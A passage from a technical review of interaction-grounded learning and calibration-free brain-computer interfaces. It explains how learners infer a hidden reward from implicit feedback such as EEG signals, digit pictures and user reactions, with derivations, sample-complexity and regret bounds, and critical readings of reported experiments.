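Results were much worse for eight people with ALS. The method got 77.9% of their letters right, compared with 97.5% for the original speller after a calibration of 15 letters. With one variant, three of the eight got no letters right, which is worse than guessing.

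The likely cause is the −0.2 δ in the first table. If the learner gets the first letter wrong and the intended letter is in a different row and column, the averages it saves are inverted, and the next letter it chooses from them is likely to be wrong too. A learner that relies on its own early answers can therefore end up with the inverted reading, even though the true reading has the largest difference. The other visual spellers flashed mixed sets of letters instead of rows and columns. With random sets, the flashes for a wrong letter include the intended letter about as often as the other flashes do, so a mistake adds noise without consistently inverting the averages.

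The patients' recordings also came from only eight electrodes, compared with about 30 in the other visual datasets, so it is hard to say how much the illness itself contributed. Sosulski and Tangermann suggest monitoring the learner's confidence and starting over if it stays unusually low, as it does when the averages are inverted.

### Coded flicker and other people's data

Newer spellers often make all the letters flicker at once, each with its own rapid code of black and white. Thielen, Sosulski and Tangermann (2024), in *Exploring new territory*, used recordings from 30 people who had looked at a grid of 20 such cells. They compared mean-difference maximisation with a method that models the brain's response to a code as the sum of its responses to single flashes. Both try out every cell's code and choose the one that fits best. The table shows how often they were right when they also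 learned from earlier letters:

| Seconds of flicker per letter | Sum of flash responses | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 52% | 39% |
| 4.2 | 86% | 75% |
| 10.5 | 96% | 94% |
| 31.5 | 97% | 94% |

With these codes, the learner relies on knowing exactly when each cell flashes and on the codes being different. It can't identify the letter from an unequal ratio of flashes to non-flashes, because the codes contain equal numbers of each. The mean-difference method could not separate two cells with exactly opposite codes. *From full calibration to zero training for a code-modulated visual evoked potentials* (2021) describes a live experiment in which the flash-response method also worked, matching a calibrated decoder after a warm-up period.

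Other recent systems avoid calibration for each user by training on labelled signals from other people. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Plug-and-Play P300-Based BCI With Zero-Training Application*, report 85.2% accuracy in live use with a decoder that never adapts to its user. Behboodi, Kinney-Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs*, applied a large pre-trained EEG model to recordings of coded flicker. In a dataset of 17 people, its accuracy was 68.8%, about the same as the 66.2% that the original study reached with 11 minutes of calibration. In another dataset of 12 people, its accuracy was 71.8%, well below the original study's 93.7%, but adding 43 seconds of labelled data from the user raised it to 92%. This approach is practical when labelled recordings from similar users exist, but it doesn't solve the problem of learning the task and the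 meanings of the signals together.

### Feedback on actions has no fixed share

A speller can fix the share of targets because it can flash every letter equally often. But when a teacher judges a learner's actions, the share of signals that mean "correct" depends on the task, so the learner can't know the share without knowing the task. Suppose a cursor in a corridor has moved left nine times and right once. Nine of the ten signals mean "correct" if the goal is at the left end, but only one does if it is at the right end. The share also changes as the learner improves, as it did in the 2015 experiment with error-related potentials.

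A designer can still fix the share of each meaning for some of the actions. If the cursor in the five-by-five grid displayed its goal-reached rings once in every square, exactly one of the 25 displays would be correct, whichever square was the goal. Hübner and colleagues similarly propose adding a tone with no function to spellers that use tones. The person would never want to select it, so the responses to it would all be non-targets. Both designs take extra time, since 24 of the 25 displays would be mistakes and one tone in six would select nothing.

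The display schedule also requires a list of goals that the learner can work through. Interaction-grounded learning has no such list, and it assumes that random actions rarely succeed instead of relying on a known frequency for each meaning.

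## Can reward be found without a list of tasks?

Scoring every task on a list stops being practical when the teacher could want almost anything. Suppose a learner sees pictures of handwritten digits and gives one of ten answers to each, and the teacher has one answer in mind for every digit. Even a learner that could already sort the pictures by digit would have to score ten billion tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to digits. A learner that can't yet sort the pictures can't list the tasks at all.

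Interaction-grounded learning (IGL), as described by Xie, Langford and colleagues in 2021, does not use a list of tasks. In each round the learner observes a context *x*, such as a picture of a digit, and takes one of K actions, such as answering "seven". It then receives feedback *y*, which depends in some unknown way on a latent reward *r* of 1 or 0.

The learner searches jointly for a policy π and a reward decoder ψ. The policy comes from a class Π, such as all linear image classifiers. The decoder comes from a class Ψ and turns feedback into a number between 0 and 1. The policy's true value V(π) is the average latent reward it earns, which the learner can't measure directly.

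### What the learner has to assume

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, argue that the problem can't be solved without assumptions. Suppose the feedback only repeats the context and the action, which together determine the reward. A perfect decoder then exists, because anyone who knew what the teacher wanted could compute the reward from the feedback. But the feedback gives the learner no new information. If an algorithm succeeds with one teacher, it fails with some other teacher who wants something different but produces exactly the same data.

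The 2021 paper therefore assumes full conditional independence: once the reward is known, the feedback carries no further information about the context or the action. In symbols,

y ⊥ (x, a) | r.

The original version of IGL assumes that the teacher has one range of reactions to success and another to failure, and that neither range depends on the picture or the answer. This assumption is demanding, since a teacher who sounds more pleased when the learner gets a difficult digit right violates it. Strictly speaking, error-related potentials violate it too, because they weaken when errors are common and would therefore differ between a learner that guesses and one that has become good. Later versions of IGL relax the assumption, for example to handle brain signals that also show which action the person has just seen.

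Even with independence, the learner cannot rule out the inverted reading. Xie, Saran and colleagues point out that for every teacher, one can construct an opposite whose rewards are all reversed and whose feedback looks identical. To tell the two apart, the learner needs a further fact that is true of only one of them.

Written feedback can avoid this difficulty. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) also hide the reward from the learner, but they assume that the learner can already check whether a hypothesis about the task is compatible with the feedback.

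### Two decoders that spoil the obvious objective

An obvious plan is to choose the policy and decoder with the highest average decoded reward,

V(π, ψ) = average of ψ(y) when the learner follows π.

This fails because a decoder that outputs 1 for all feedback gives every policy a perfect score, so the score doesn't distinguish good policies from bad ones. An inverted decoder, which outputs 1 after failures and 0 after successes, also gives a perfect score to a policy that is always wrong.

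Xie, Langford and colleagues deal with both by subtracting the decoded reward of a policy π_bad that is known to do badly. Usually this is the policy of acting at random. The objective becomes

J(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ).

The decoder that outputs 1 for everything now scores 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction also helps against the inverted decoder, but showing why takes a few lines of algebra.

Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and ψ₀ its average output after a failure. Under full conditional independence these two numbers are the same for every context and action. A policy with value V(π) succeeds in a share V(π) of rounds and fails in the rest, so

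V(π, ψ) = V(π) · ψ₁ + [1 − V(π)] · ψ₀ = ψ₀ + V(π) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The bad policy's decoded reward has the same form, with the same ψ₀ and ψ₁. Subtracting it removes the first term:

J(π, ψ) = [V(π) − V(π_bad)] · (ψ₁ − ψ₀).

The first factor is the policy's true advantage over the bad policy. The second is the decoder's quality, which is 1 for a perfect decoder, 0 for a useless one and −1 for a perfectly inverted one. The learner can compute the left-hand side from its data, even though both factors on the right involve the hidden reward.

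If the feedback also depended on the action, ψ₀ could differ between the two policies and the first term would no longer cancel. A learner could then raise J by producing unusual feedback instead of satisfying the teacher.

### Why the reward has to be rare

A product of two numbers is positive if both are positive, but also if both are negative. An inverted decoder combined with a policy worse than the bad one therefore still gets a positive score. In the digit task, a random answer is right one time in ten, and the possible pairs score as follows:

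| Policy | Decoder | Decoded reward of the policy | Decoded reward of random answers | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | correct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Always right | outputs 1 for everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | inverted | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Always wrong | correct | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Always wrong | inverted | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The true solution scores 0.9 and the inverted solution scores 0.1. The inverted solution scores low because random answers are already wrong nine times in ten, which leaves little room to do worse than random.

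With only two actions, one of them right, a random policy earns 0.5. The true solution scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the inverted one scores (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, so the data can't distinguish them. If most actions were right, the inverted solution would score higher.

The general condition is that the best true solution must beat the best inverted one:

[V(π*) − V(π_bad)] · max (ψ₁ − ψ₀) > [V(π_bad) − V(π_worst)] · max (ψ₀ − ψ₁).

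Here π* and π_worst are the best and worst policies in Π, and each maximum runs over the decoders in Ψ. If Ψ contains the opposite of every decoder, the two maxima are equal and drop out. The condition then requires the bad policy's reward to be closer to the worst policy's than to the best one's.

Rare reward alone does not guarantee that the true solution outscores the inverted one. Suppose the pictures are so blurred that the best policy in Π is right 15% of the time, random answers are right 10% of the time, and the worst policy is never right. The true solution then scores 0.05 and the inverted one 0.10, so the learner comes to avoid right answers. The learner needs a task on which it can do well and random actions do badly.

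The bad policy doesn't have to be random, so the case with two actions can be solved too. Suppose the designer adds a third action that the teacher never wants. Always choosing it earns 0, so the true solution scores 1 and no inverted solution can score more than 0. The added action serves the same purpose as the "stop" action in the corridor, whose meaning the learner knew in the middle squares. A policy known to be *good* can also show which solution is inverted, as Xie, Saran and colleagues note, as long as the learner knows that it is good and not merely that it is extreme.

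Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, state a stricter version for feedback whose meaning may vary with the context. Let f(x, a) be the expected reward of action *a* in context *x*. For every context they require

Σₐ f(x, a) ≤ α < K/2 and maxₐ f(x, a) ≥ θ > α/(K − α).

The first part requires rewards to be rare, and the second requires at least one action to be good enough. If one answer in ten is right, the best answer only needs an expected reward above 1/9. If the ten expected rewards add up to 4, it needs more than 2/3. In the 2021 setting, a success looks the same in every context, so the learner can work out what the feedback means in contexts where the answer is clear and apply that meaning in the others. If the meaning can change from one context to the next, the learner can't do this, and each context has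 to meet the condition separately.

### How much data it takes

The learner can compare policies without following each one in turn. It can act at random for *n* rounds and use the same record to evaluate every pair (π, ψ). For each pair, it averages ψ(y) over the rounds in which the random action matched the one π would have taken. With ten actions, about a tenth of the rounds match.

If Π and Ψ are finite, with |Π| policies and |Ψ| decoders, standard bounds make all these estimates accurate at the same time, with probability at least 1 − δ, to within roughly

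√( K · ln(|Π| |Ψ| / δ) / n ).

Let η be the margin by which the true solution beats the inverted one. The estimates must be more accurate than η, so up to a constant factor the learner needs

n ≈ K · ln(|Π| |Ψ| / δ) / η².

The 2021 guarantee has two stages for this reason. Until the learner has enough data to exclude the inverted solution, its choice can be worse than guessing, because that solution comes with a policy that systematically favors the wrong actions. Once it has enough data, the learner is sure to move in the right direction, and its shortfall against the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

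With a million policies, a million decoders and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 31. Without its constant factor, the formula gives about 480 rounds for ten actions with one right answer, where η is 0.8. With 100 actions of which 49 are right, η falls to 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 and the formula gives about 7.7 million rounds.

The number of policies and decoders enters the formula only through its logarithm, so a thousand times as many policies would raise the first figure by less than a quarter. This is why IGL doesn't need a short list of tasks, at least statistically. But the formula assumes that the learner finds the best-scoring pair, and a trillion pairs are too many to check one by one. In practice the learner starts with a random policy and decoder and adjusts both in small steps, so it may get stuck on a worse pair.

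### What exploring costs

Random actions usually disappoint the teacher, so the learner loses reward while collecting this data. Researchers measure this loss as regret, which is how much less total reward the learner earns than the best policy would over T rounds. Xie, Langford and colleagues prove that the regret of their algorithm, E2G, grows no faster than T^(2/3), ignoring factors that depend only weakly on T or not at all.

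A simple schedule shows where such an exponent comes from. If the learner explores for *n* rounds, it loses at most *n* in that time. In each later round it loses something proportional to 1/√n, because its policy is that far from the best. The total is about

n + C · T / √n

for some constant C. This is smallest when *n* is proportional to T^(2/3), and the total then grows at the same rate. Ignoring constants, a learner would lose 100 of its first 1,000 rewards but only 10,000 of its first million. The share it loses falls from 10% to 1%. A learner that sees the reward can do better, with regret that grows as √T, or about 1,000 in a million rounds.

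In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of schedule to get a bound of order T^(2/3) for feedback that varies with the context. The bound is larger when rewards are less rare. With ten actions, it is nearly five times as large when four of them are right as when only one is.

All of these results concern single rounds, where the learner acts once and gets feedback on that action. In a conversation, however, an assistant may ask questions or use tools before it gives the answer that pleases or annoys the user. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* as the first work to cover personalised feedback on several steps. Their learner gets feedback only at the end of each episode, and its regret over T episodes grows as T^(3/4). Again ignoring constants, that means about 32,000 lost rewards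 in a million episodes, compared with 10,000 in a million single rounds.

Longer episodes can create a new kind of tie, because an episode may end in a state where every action earns the same reward *c*, such as a conversation that has gone so badly that no reply will help. The learner can't compare better and worse actions there. Since feedback may mean different things in different final states, it also can't tell whether the person is uniformly annoyed or uniformly pleased. Zhang and colleagues conclude that someone has to supply *c*, and suggest that a designer could set it to 0 for failures such as a generic "I don't know".

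### The digit experiment

Xie, Langford and colleagues tried E2G on MNIST, a standard collection of scanned handwritten digits. The learner saw a digit and answered with a number from 0 to 9. The feedback was another picture from the collection, a handwritten 1 after a right answer and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. Nothing told the learner that the 1 was good news. They compared it with two learners that had more information, and averaged the results over 16 runs:

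| What the learner received after each answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct digit (ordinary supervised learning) | 90.6% |
| Whether its answer was right | 85.6% |
| A picture of a 0 or a 1, with no explanation | 82.2% |

Of the 8.4 points lost, 5 are lost because the learner finds out only whether its answer was right, and a wrong answer leaves nine other digits possible. The other 3.4 are lost because the learner doesn't know what the feedback means. This second figure is uncertain because the 82.2% has a spread of 4.3 points either way.

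A program, not a person, chose the pictures, and its choices met the method's assumptions exactly. The kind of picture depended only on the reward, random answers were right one time in ten, and zeros and ones are easy to tell apart. The experiment shows that a learner can find the hidden reward by training on the objective, which was not obvious given how many wrong pairs there are. It does not show how closely a person's reactions would fit those assumptions.

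### When the feedback is noisy

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* repeated the digit task but replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the feedback pictures. In one version, the replacements were handwritten letters, a "t" for true after a right answer and an "f" for false after a wrong one. In three others, they were digits that depended on the learner's answer, on the digit it had to identify, or on both. E2G's accuracy dropped in all four versions.

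The paper's explanation is that noise makes the feedback for success and failure look alike. This is plainly true of the replacement digits, because a picture of a 1 could now follow a wrong answer. It explains the letters less well, because a "t" never follows a wrong answer. A decoder that can read both letters and digits could therefore still be perfect, and full conditional independence still holds. With letters, the problem may be in the training rather than in the information available.

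Noise that affects both meanings equally shouldn't favour the inverted solution. If a decoder misreads one reaction in ten, its quality ψ₁ − ψ₀ falls from 1 to 0.8. The true solution then scores 0.72 instead of 0.9, and the inverted one 0.08 instead of 0.1. The ratio of the two scores stays the same, but the learner needs about 1.6 times as much data to tell the solutions apart.

The same paper proposes a different objective, which uses conditional independence as a test of the decoder. It relies on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, which is zero when the two are independent. If R_ψ is the decoded reward, the learner minimises

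I(y; x, a | R_ψ) − β · I(x, a; R_ψ).

The first term measures how much information the feedback still carries about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. It is zero if the decoder has captured everything that links the feedback to them. The second term, weighted by a β that the designer chooses, favours decoders whose output depends on the context and action. This rules out a decoder that always outputs the same value, and it makes the result less sensitive to noise.

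A decoder and its opposite get the same score on this measure, so the learner then keeps the one that gives the random policy a decoded reward below 0.5. Like E2G's 2021 objective, this check relies on reward being rare, but it is more tolerant of a weak policy. With the blurred pictures, where the best policy was right only 15% of the time, E2G's objective scored the inverted solution higher. The new check would still choose correctly if the decoder were accurate, because the random policy's decoded reward would be 0.1 with the correct decoder and 0.9 with its opposite, however good the best policy is.

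With clean feedback the new method reached 81.6%, about the same as E2G. With 10% letters it reached 71.0%, and it beat E2G at every noise level. But the spread at 10% letters was 16 points, so some runs went well and others badly, and a learner with no access to the reward cannot directly tell which kind it has had. The method's developers suspect that the variation comes from the starting values and the difficulty of training several networks together, which Xie, Langford and colleagues had also reported. Without the second term, the method averaged only 55.7% even with clean feedback, and the spread was 27 points.

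### Why not sort the feedback first?

A simpler method, it seems, would be for the learner to collect feedback on random actions, sort it into two groups by similarity, and label the smaller group "success", since random actions seldom succeed. The learner could then train a policy as usual. This would probably work on the digit task, because zeros and ones look very different and the ones would make up about a tenth of the pictures.

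Xie, Langford and colleagues prove that finding reward without a list of tasks can't work in general. Their proof uses ten environments whose feedback has the same distribution, and a version with ten symbols shows the idea. As before, one answer in ten is right. In environment 3, a right answer always produces symbol 3, while a wrong answer produces one of the other nine symbols at random. The other environments work the same way, each with its own symbol for a right answer.

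Now the learner answers at random in environment 3. Symbol 3 appears in a tenth of the rounds, because a tenth of the answers are right. Each of the other symbols appears in 0.9 × 1/9 of the rounds, which is also a tenth. The same calculation holds in every environment, so all ten environments produce the ten symbols equally often.

A method that uses only the feedback receives the same input in all ten environments, so it must treat them alike. If it takes symbol 7 to mean success, it is right in environment 7 and wrong in the other nine. Choosing a symbol at random would also be right one time in ten on average, and more data doesn't help. In environment 3, symbol 7 appears only after wrong answers, so a policy trained to get symbol 7 would learn to avoid the right ones.

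The joint objective avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the learner did before each symbol appeared. In environment 3, a decoder that outputs 1 only for symbol 3 scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 with the right policy. A decoder that outputs 1 only for symbol 7 scores highest with a policy that is always wrong. Symbol 7 then appears in a ninth of the rounds instead of a tenth, which gives a score of about 0.01. Even the inverted decoder, which outputs 1 for every symbol except 3, scores only 0.1.

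Clustering can't find even the right two groups in these ten environments, though it might with spoken words. The proof applies to methods that fix the groups before using contexts and actions, and it doesn't show how often real feedback is like this.

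## What if people signal in different ways?

E2G, the 2021 method, assumes full conditional independence, which few people's reactions satisfy. Researchers have since relaxed this assumption in two ways, but each requires something else instead.

| Apart from the reward, feedback may depend on | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | y ⊥ (x, a) given r | a buzzer that sounds after every mistake |
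| the action | y ⊥ x given a and r | brain activity that also reflects what is on the screen |
| the context, including the user | y ⊥ a given x and r | one reader clicks on articles they like, another on articles that annoy them |

### When the feedback also reflects the action

Suppose a person thinks of a number, and a machine displays a guess and records the person's brain activity. The recording reflects both the number on the screen and whether that number is the right one.

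In 2022, Xie and colleagues used a small example to show that E2G fails on feedback like this. The example has ten contexts, numbered 1 to 10, and the right answer in each is the context's number. The feedback is the number the learner gave if the answer was wrong, and the next number if it was right, with 1 following 10.

A learner that is always right receives each of the ten numbers equally often, and so does a learner that guesses. E2G's decoder sees only the feedback, so it can't tell the two apart, and the best policy scores 0. A learner that always answers 1, however, receives a 1 in nine rounds out of ten, compared with one in ten for guessing. With a decoder that outputs 1 only for that number, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it is right no more often than a guesser. (The paper gets 0.9 with a decoder for the number 2, but this learner sees a 2 only when it happens to be right,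 so that decoder would score 0. The conclusion still holds.)

The solution is to study each action separately. In the rounds where the learner answered 7, the action is always the same, so it can't explain why the feedback varies. By assumption, the context affects the feedback only through the reward. If the feedback varies with the context in these rounds, it must be because the reward does too.

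For every action *a*, the new algorithm, AI-IGL, trains a predictor *f*, which estimates the reward from the context, and a decoder ψ, which estimates it from the feedback. It looks for the pair whose outputs rise and fall together:

J_a(f, ψ) = average of f(x) · ψ(y) − [average of f(x)] · [average of ψ(y)].

All the averages are over rounds with action *a*. The second term is what the product would average if contexts and feedback were paired at random. If ρ_a is the share of these rounds that earned the reward, the objective works out as

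J_a(f, ψ) = ρ_a · (1 − ρ_a) · (f₁ − f₀) · (ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where the subscripts 1 and 0 mark average outputs after success and after failure. The score is highest when the predictor and the decoder both separate successes from failures as well as they can.

It is equally high if both are inverted, so the learner has to rule out the inverted reading separately for each action. Xie and colleagues usually assume that all constant policies are bad, meaning that any single answer is right in well under half of the contexts. The learner can then check each decoder on randomly chosen actions and invert any whose average output is above one half.

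This is a stronger condition than E2G's. Suppose 60% of the pictures in the digit task are sevens. Random answers are right only one time in ten, which satisfies E2G's condition. But the answer "seven" is right 60% of the time, so AI-IGL would invert a correct decoder for that answer and learn to answer "seven" for every digit except seven. A designer who knew that sevens were common could reverse the check for that answer.

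The method also needs every action to be right more often in some contexts than in others, because otherwise the context and the feedback share no information for it to detect. Its guarantee also requires more data than E2G's, since the number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of actions rather than in proportion to it. For ten actions, that means a hundred times as many rounds, ignoring constants, although such bounds often overstate what a learner needs in practice.

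Xie and colleagues compared AI-IGL with the 2021 method and with a learner that sees the reward:

| Test | Sees the reward | AI-IGL | 2021 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, feedback reflects the action | 87.6% | 83.6% | 9.2% |
| Handwritten digits, feedback reflects only the reward | 87.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| 271 classification datasets | 58.0% | 35.7% | 15.7% |
| The 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples | 58.4% | 50.1% | 11.9% |
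| Simulated brain scans, 1% noise | – | 89.1% | 32.6% |
| Simulated brain scans, 10% noise | – | 64.3% | 33.3% |

In the first test, the feedback was a picture of a digit three below the learner's answer if the answer was wrong and three above if it was right, counting in a circle from 0 to 9. An answer of 5 produced a 2 if wrong and an 8 if right. The second test suggests that allowing for the action does little harm when the feedback doesn't reflect it.

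Always giving a dataset's most common answer would be right 25.3% of the time on average across the 271 datasets, only about ten percentage points less than AI-IGL. This makes AI-IGL's results less impressive than the comparison with the 2021 method suggests. AI-IGL's lead over this baseline is much larger on the big datasets, which fits the method's need for data.

In the last two tests, a simulator based on real human scans produced the signals for imagining a 7, 8 or 9, for seeing the machine's guess, and for judging that guess. The researchers mixed the last two signals to make the feedback. The 2021 method learned nothing and did no better than random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. AI-IGL did learn, but its accuracy fell 25 points when the noise rose from 1% to 10%.

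### Enforcing independence anyway

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* keeps the original assumption and tests decoders against it using mutual information. Mutual information is hard to compute directly for pictures, so the method trains extra networks to distinguish real combinations of context, action and feedback from shuffled ones. The better a network can distinguish them, the more information the parts of the real combinations share.

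This approach still works when a small share of the feedback breaks the rule it relies on. Accuracy was 73.6% when 10% of the feedback pictures depended on the learner's answer, 72.1% when that 10% depended on the digit the learner had to identify, and 65.2% when it depended on both. But the other 90% of the pictures still followed the original rule, so the test doesn't show what happens when the meaning of all feedback varies.

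A more direct approach is to give the decoder the context and action as well as the feedback, so that it can interpret each user's signals differently. The researchers tried this, and the decoder did worse in every test. Accuracy fell from 81.6% to 62.5% with clean feedback, and from 73.6% to 49.6% with the pictures that depended on the learner's answer. This is probably because such a decoder can compute its output from the context and action alone and ignore the feedback, which is the only evidence of what the teacher wants.

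### Predicting the action from the reaction

Differences between users are hard to avoid in recommendation systems, because these systems usually learn from clicks and other behaviour that was never meant as feedback. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which people clicked on news articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. In another study, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. If half the users click when they are pleased and the other half when they are annoyed, a decoder that interprets all clicks the same way cannot tell pleasure from annoyance.

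Maghakian and colleagues allow users to differ from one another but assume that each user shows satisfaction in the same way for all content. Their learner trains a classifier to predict, from the user and the reaction, which action the learner had just taken. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the learner has a record of its own actions. By assumption, a user's reaction depends on the action only through the reward, so the reaction can help the classifier only by revealing something about the reward.

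Bayes' rule gives the probability of an action after the reaction:

P(a | x, y) = P(a | x) · P(y | x, a) / P(y | x).

Splitting this by reward and applying the assumption gives

P(a | x, y) = Σ_r P(r | x, y) · [ P(r | x, a) · P(a | x) / Σ_b P(r | x, b) · P(b | x) ].

The first factor is the probability of each reward given this user's reaction. The expression in brackets is the share of action *a* among the rounds in which this user's reward was *r*. Maghakian and colleagues also assume that the reaction reveals the reward exactly, so only one term of the sum remains.

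Suppose there are five actions, one of them is right, and the learner chooses at random:

| Action | Probability before the reaction | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 1/5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each wrong one | 1/5 | 0 | 1/4 |

The learner infers a success if the probability of the action it took has more than doubled, which here means exceeding 2/5. A success raises the probability from 1/5 to 1, and a failure raises it only to 1/4. The form of the reaction doesn't matter. If a user says "terrible" when pleased, "terrible" will follow only the right action, and the learner will count it as a success.

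The threshold is twice the original probability because of the assumption that rewards are rare. If more than half of all random actions fail, the denominator in brackets is greater than 1/2 for failures, so a failure can never more than double an action's probability. With *K* equally likely actions of which *s* are right, the probability is 1/*s* after a success and 1/(*K* − *s*) after a failure, and the threshold is 2/*K*. The rule works as long as *s* is less than *K*/2. If three of the five actions were right, a success would give 1/3 and a failure 1/2, so the learner would mistake failures for successes.

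The rule also fails when there are two actions and only one is right. Each action starts with a probability of 1/2, and no probability can be more than twice that. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the right action has probability 1 after a success and the wrong action has probability 1 after a failure. This is the same tie as in the corridor with a goal at each end.

A reaction doesn't trigger the rule just by being unusual. If a user sighs once in a hundred rounds whatever the learner does, every action still has a probability of 1/5 after a sigh.

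As the learner improves, its successes stop being rare. It corrects for this by weighting each round by 1/[K · P(a | x)], which makes the data resemble random choices. If it takes the right action 80% of the time and each of the four others 5% of the time, rounds with the right action get a weight of 1/4 and the other rounds get a weight of 4, so each of the five actions has the same total weight on average.

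Maghakian and colleagues tested the rule on simulated users with opposite conventions. The learner had to classify examples from Covertype, a dataset about forests. Each example came with one of 100 user names, and that user responded to the learner's answer with one of 100 words. Half of the users chose from 50 "good" words when the answer was right and from 50 "bad" words when it was wrong, while the other half did the reverse. The learner knew which user was responding, but not what any word meant or which convention each user followed. Its model represented each user and each word as a point on a plane, and the users separated cleanly into two groups, as did the words.

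### Why dislikes can look like success

The method had a serious problem when Maghakian and colleagues applied it to data from a real image recommendation service. The learner sometimes tried to get obviously negative reactions.

The rule can detect that an action made a difference to the user, but not whether the difference was good. Suppose a user likes one of five pictures, hates another and ignores the other three. A like or a dislike reveals which picture was shown, so that picture has a probability of 1. After no reaction, each of the three ignored pictures has a probability of 1/3, which is below the threshold of 2/5. A learner with only two categories, success and failure, therefore counts both the like and the dislike as successes.

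The researchers added a third value for the reward: 1 for satisfaction, 0 for indifference and −1 for dissatisfaction. To tell the two extremes apart, the learner needs at least one reaction that someone has marked as definitely negative, such as a click on a dislike button. This reaction must never follow satisfaction, but it doesn't have to follow every disappointment. The decoded reward becomes

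- 0 if the action's probability has not more than doubled;
- −1/λ if it has, and the reaction is on the negative list;
- 1 if it has, and the reaction is not on the list.

Here λ is the share of dissatisfied reactions that are on the list. The penalty has to be large because the learner misreads the dissatisfied reactions that are not on the list. Suppose that a picture the user hates gets a dislike 20% of the time and a skip 80% of the time, and that both reactions pass the threshold. Each skip counts as 1 and each dislike as −5, so the picture averages 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, just below the 0 for an ignored picture.

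The designer must set λ without seeing how satisfied users are. With λ at 0.5 in this example, a dislike would count as only −2, and the hated picture would average 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. The learner would then choose pictures that people hate over pictures they ignore. Overestimating how often unhappy users press the dislike button can bring back the original problem.

In a simulation where dissatisfied users skipped 80% of the time, the three-state learner quickly found what they liked, while the two-state learner alternated between pleasing and annoying them. The three-state learner needed more data when dislikes were rarer. But each simulated reaction occurred in only one of the three states, and real users sometimes press the wrong button.

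The test on the recommendation service covered millions of interactions. Users could click on a picture, like it, dislike it or do nothing. The table shows the change from the service's existing system, whose reward engineers had designed by hand, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | +0.5% (−7.4 to +9.1) | −5.1% (−8.6 to −1.2) | +33.7% (+14.1 to +55.7) |
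| Three states | +6.7% (−0.1 to +15.2) | +2.9% (−1.5 to +5.4) | +7.2% (−24.9 to +27.4) |

The three-state learner roughly matched the existing system. All three of its intervals include zero, so this comparison doesn't support the paper's later statement that the learner did better. Still, matching a reward that engineers had refined by hand is a useful result for a learner whose only clue was which reactions were negative.

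A second comparison, from a different period, included a system trained to maximise clicks. The three-state learner got 1.0% more clicks, 2.6% more likes and 8.2% fewer dislikes. The click-trained system, surprisingly, got 2.1% fewer clicks, along with 4.1% fewer likes and 31.1% more dislikes. The paper describes these as changes relative to the click-trained system, but it also lists changes for that system, so the baseline is probably the existing system again. The users' actual satisfaction is unknown in both comparisons, since clicks, likes and dislikes were the only evidence.

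### News readers on Facebook

Maghakian and colleagues also simulated news recommendations using 2016 Facebook posts by ABC News, CBS News, CNN, Fox News and The New York Times. Each outlet's simulated readers reacted in their own way. The researchers told the three-state learner only that the "angry" reaction was negative. They compared it with two systems that used rewards Facebook had once favoured: one maximised emoji reactions other than likes, and the other maximised comments.

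The emoji system maximised dissatisfaction among CBS and CNN readers, who used many of the emojis to show displeasure. The comment system did well for CBS readers but made readers of ABC, Fox and The New York Times less satisfied. Only the three-state learner consistently chose posts that readers of all five outlets enjoyed.

The simulation shows how a fixed reward can suit some groups and fail others. It is weaker evidence about actual readers, because the researchers had to estimate satisfaction from the posts' reaction counts and then generate new reactions from those estimates.

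Facebook's reactions also show where the method's main assumption can fail. A reader may choose "sad" for a good obituary and "haha" for a good joke. Suppose one of five articles is an obituary, and the reader responds with "sad" only to that one. Given that reaction, the probability that the article was the obituary is 1, so the learner counts it as a success even if the reader thought it was badly written. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can depend on the content as well as the user. They consider the problem intractable if this dependence is unrestricted, but think a more limited one might be manageable.

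### An estimate that never exceeds the reward

Maghakian and colleagues gave no guarantee that their learner would find a good policy. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues provided one for rewards that take only two values. They also allowed for chance, since the same answer may please a user one time and not another.

If f(x, a) is the chance that action *a* succeeds with user *x* and the learner chooses at random, the action's probability after the reaction is

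f(x, a) / Σ_b f(x, b) after a success, and [1 − f(x, a)] / [K − Σ_b f(x, b)] after a failure.

For example, suppose the best of five actions succeeds 90% of the time and the others 10% of the time. The chances add up to 1.3, which gives these probabilities:

| Action | Chance of success | Probability after a success | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best one | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
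| Each of the others | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at θ/α, the ratio of the two limits in their condition for rare rewards. Here θ = 0.9 and α = 1.3, so the threshold is 0.69. The learner counts every success of the best action, because its probability reaches the threshold. It misses the occasional successes of the other actions, whose probability is 0.08, but it never counts a failure as a success.

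The estimated reward is therefore never higher than the true reward, and the two are equal for the best action. These errors are harmless when the learner chooses a policy, because they may lower the estimates for worse policies but can't raise any of them above the estimate for the best one.

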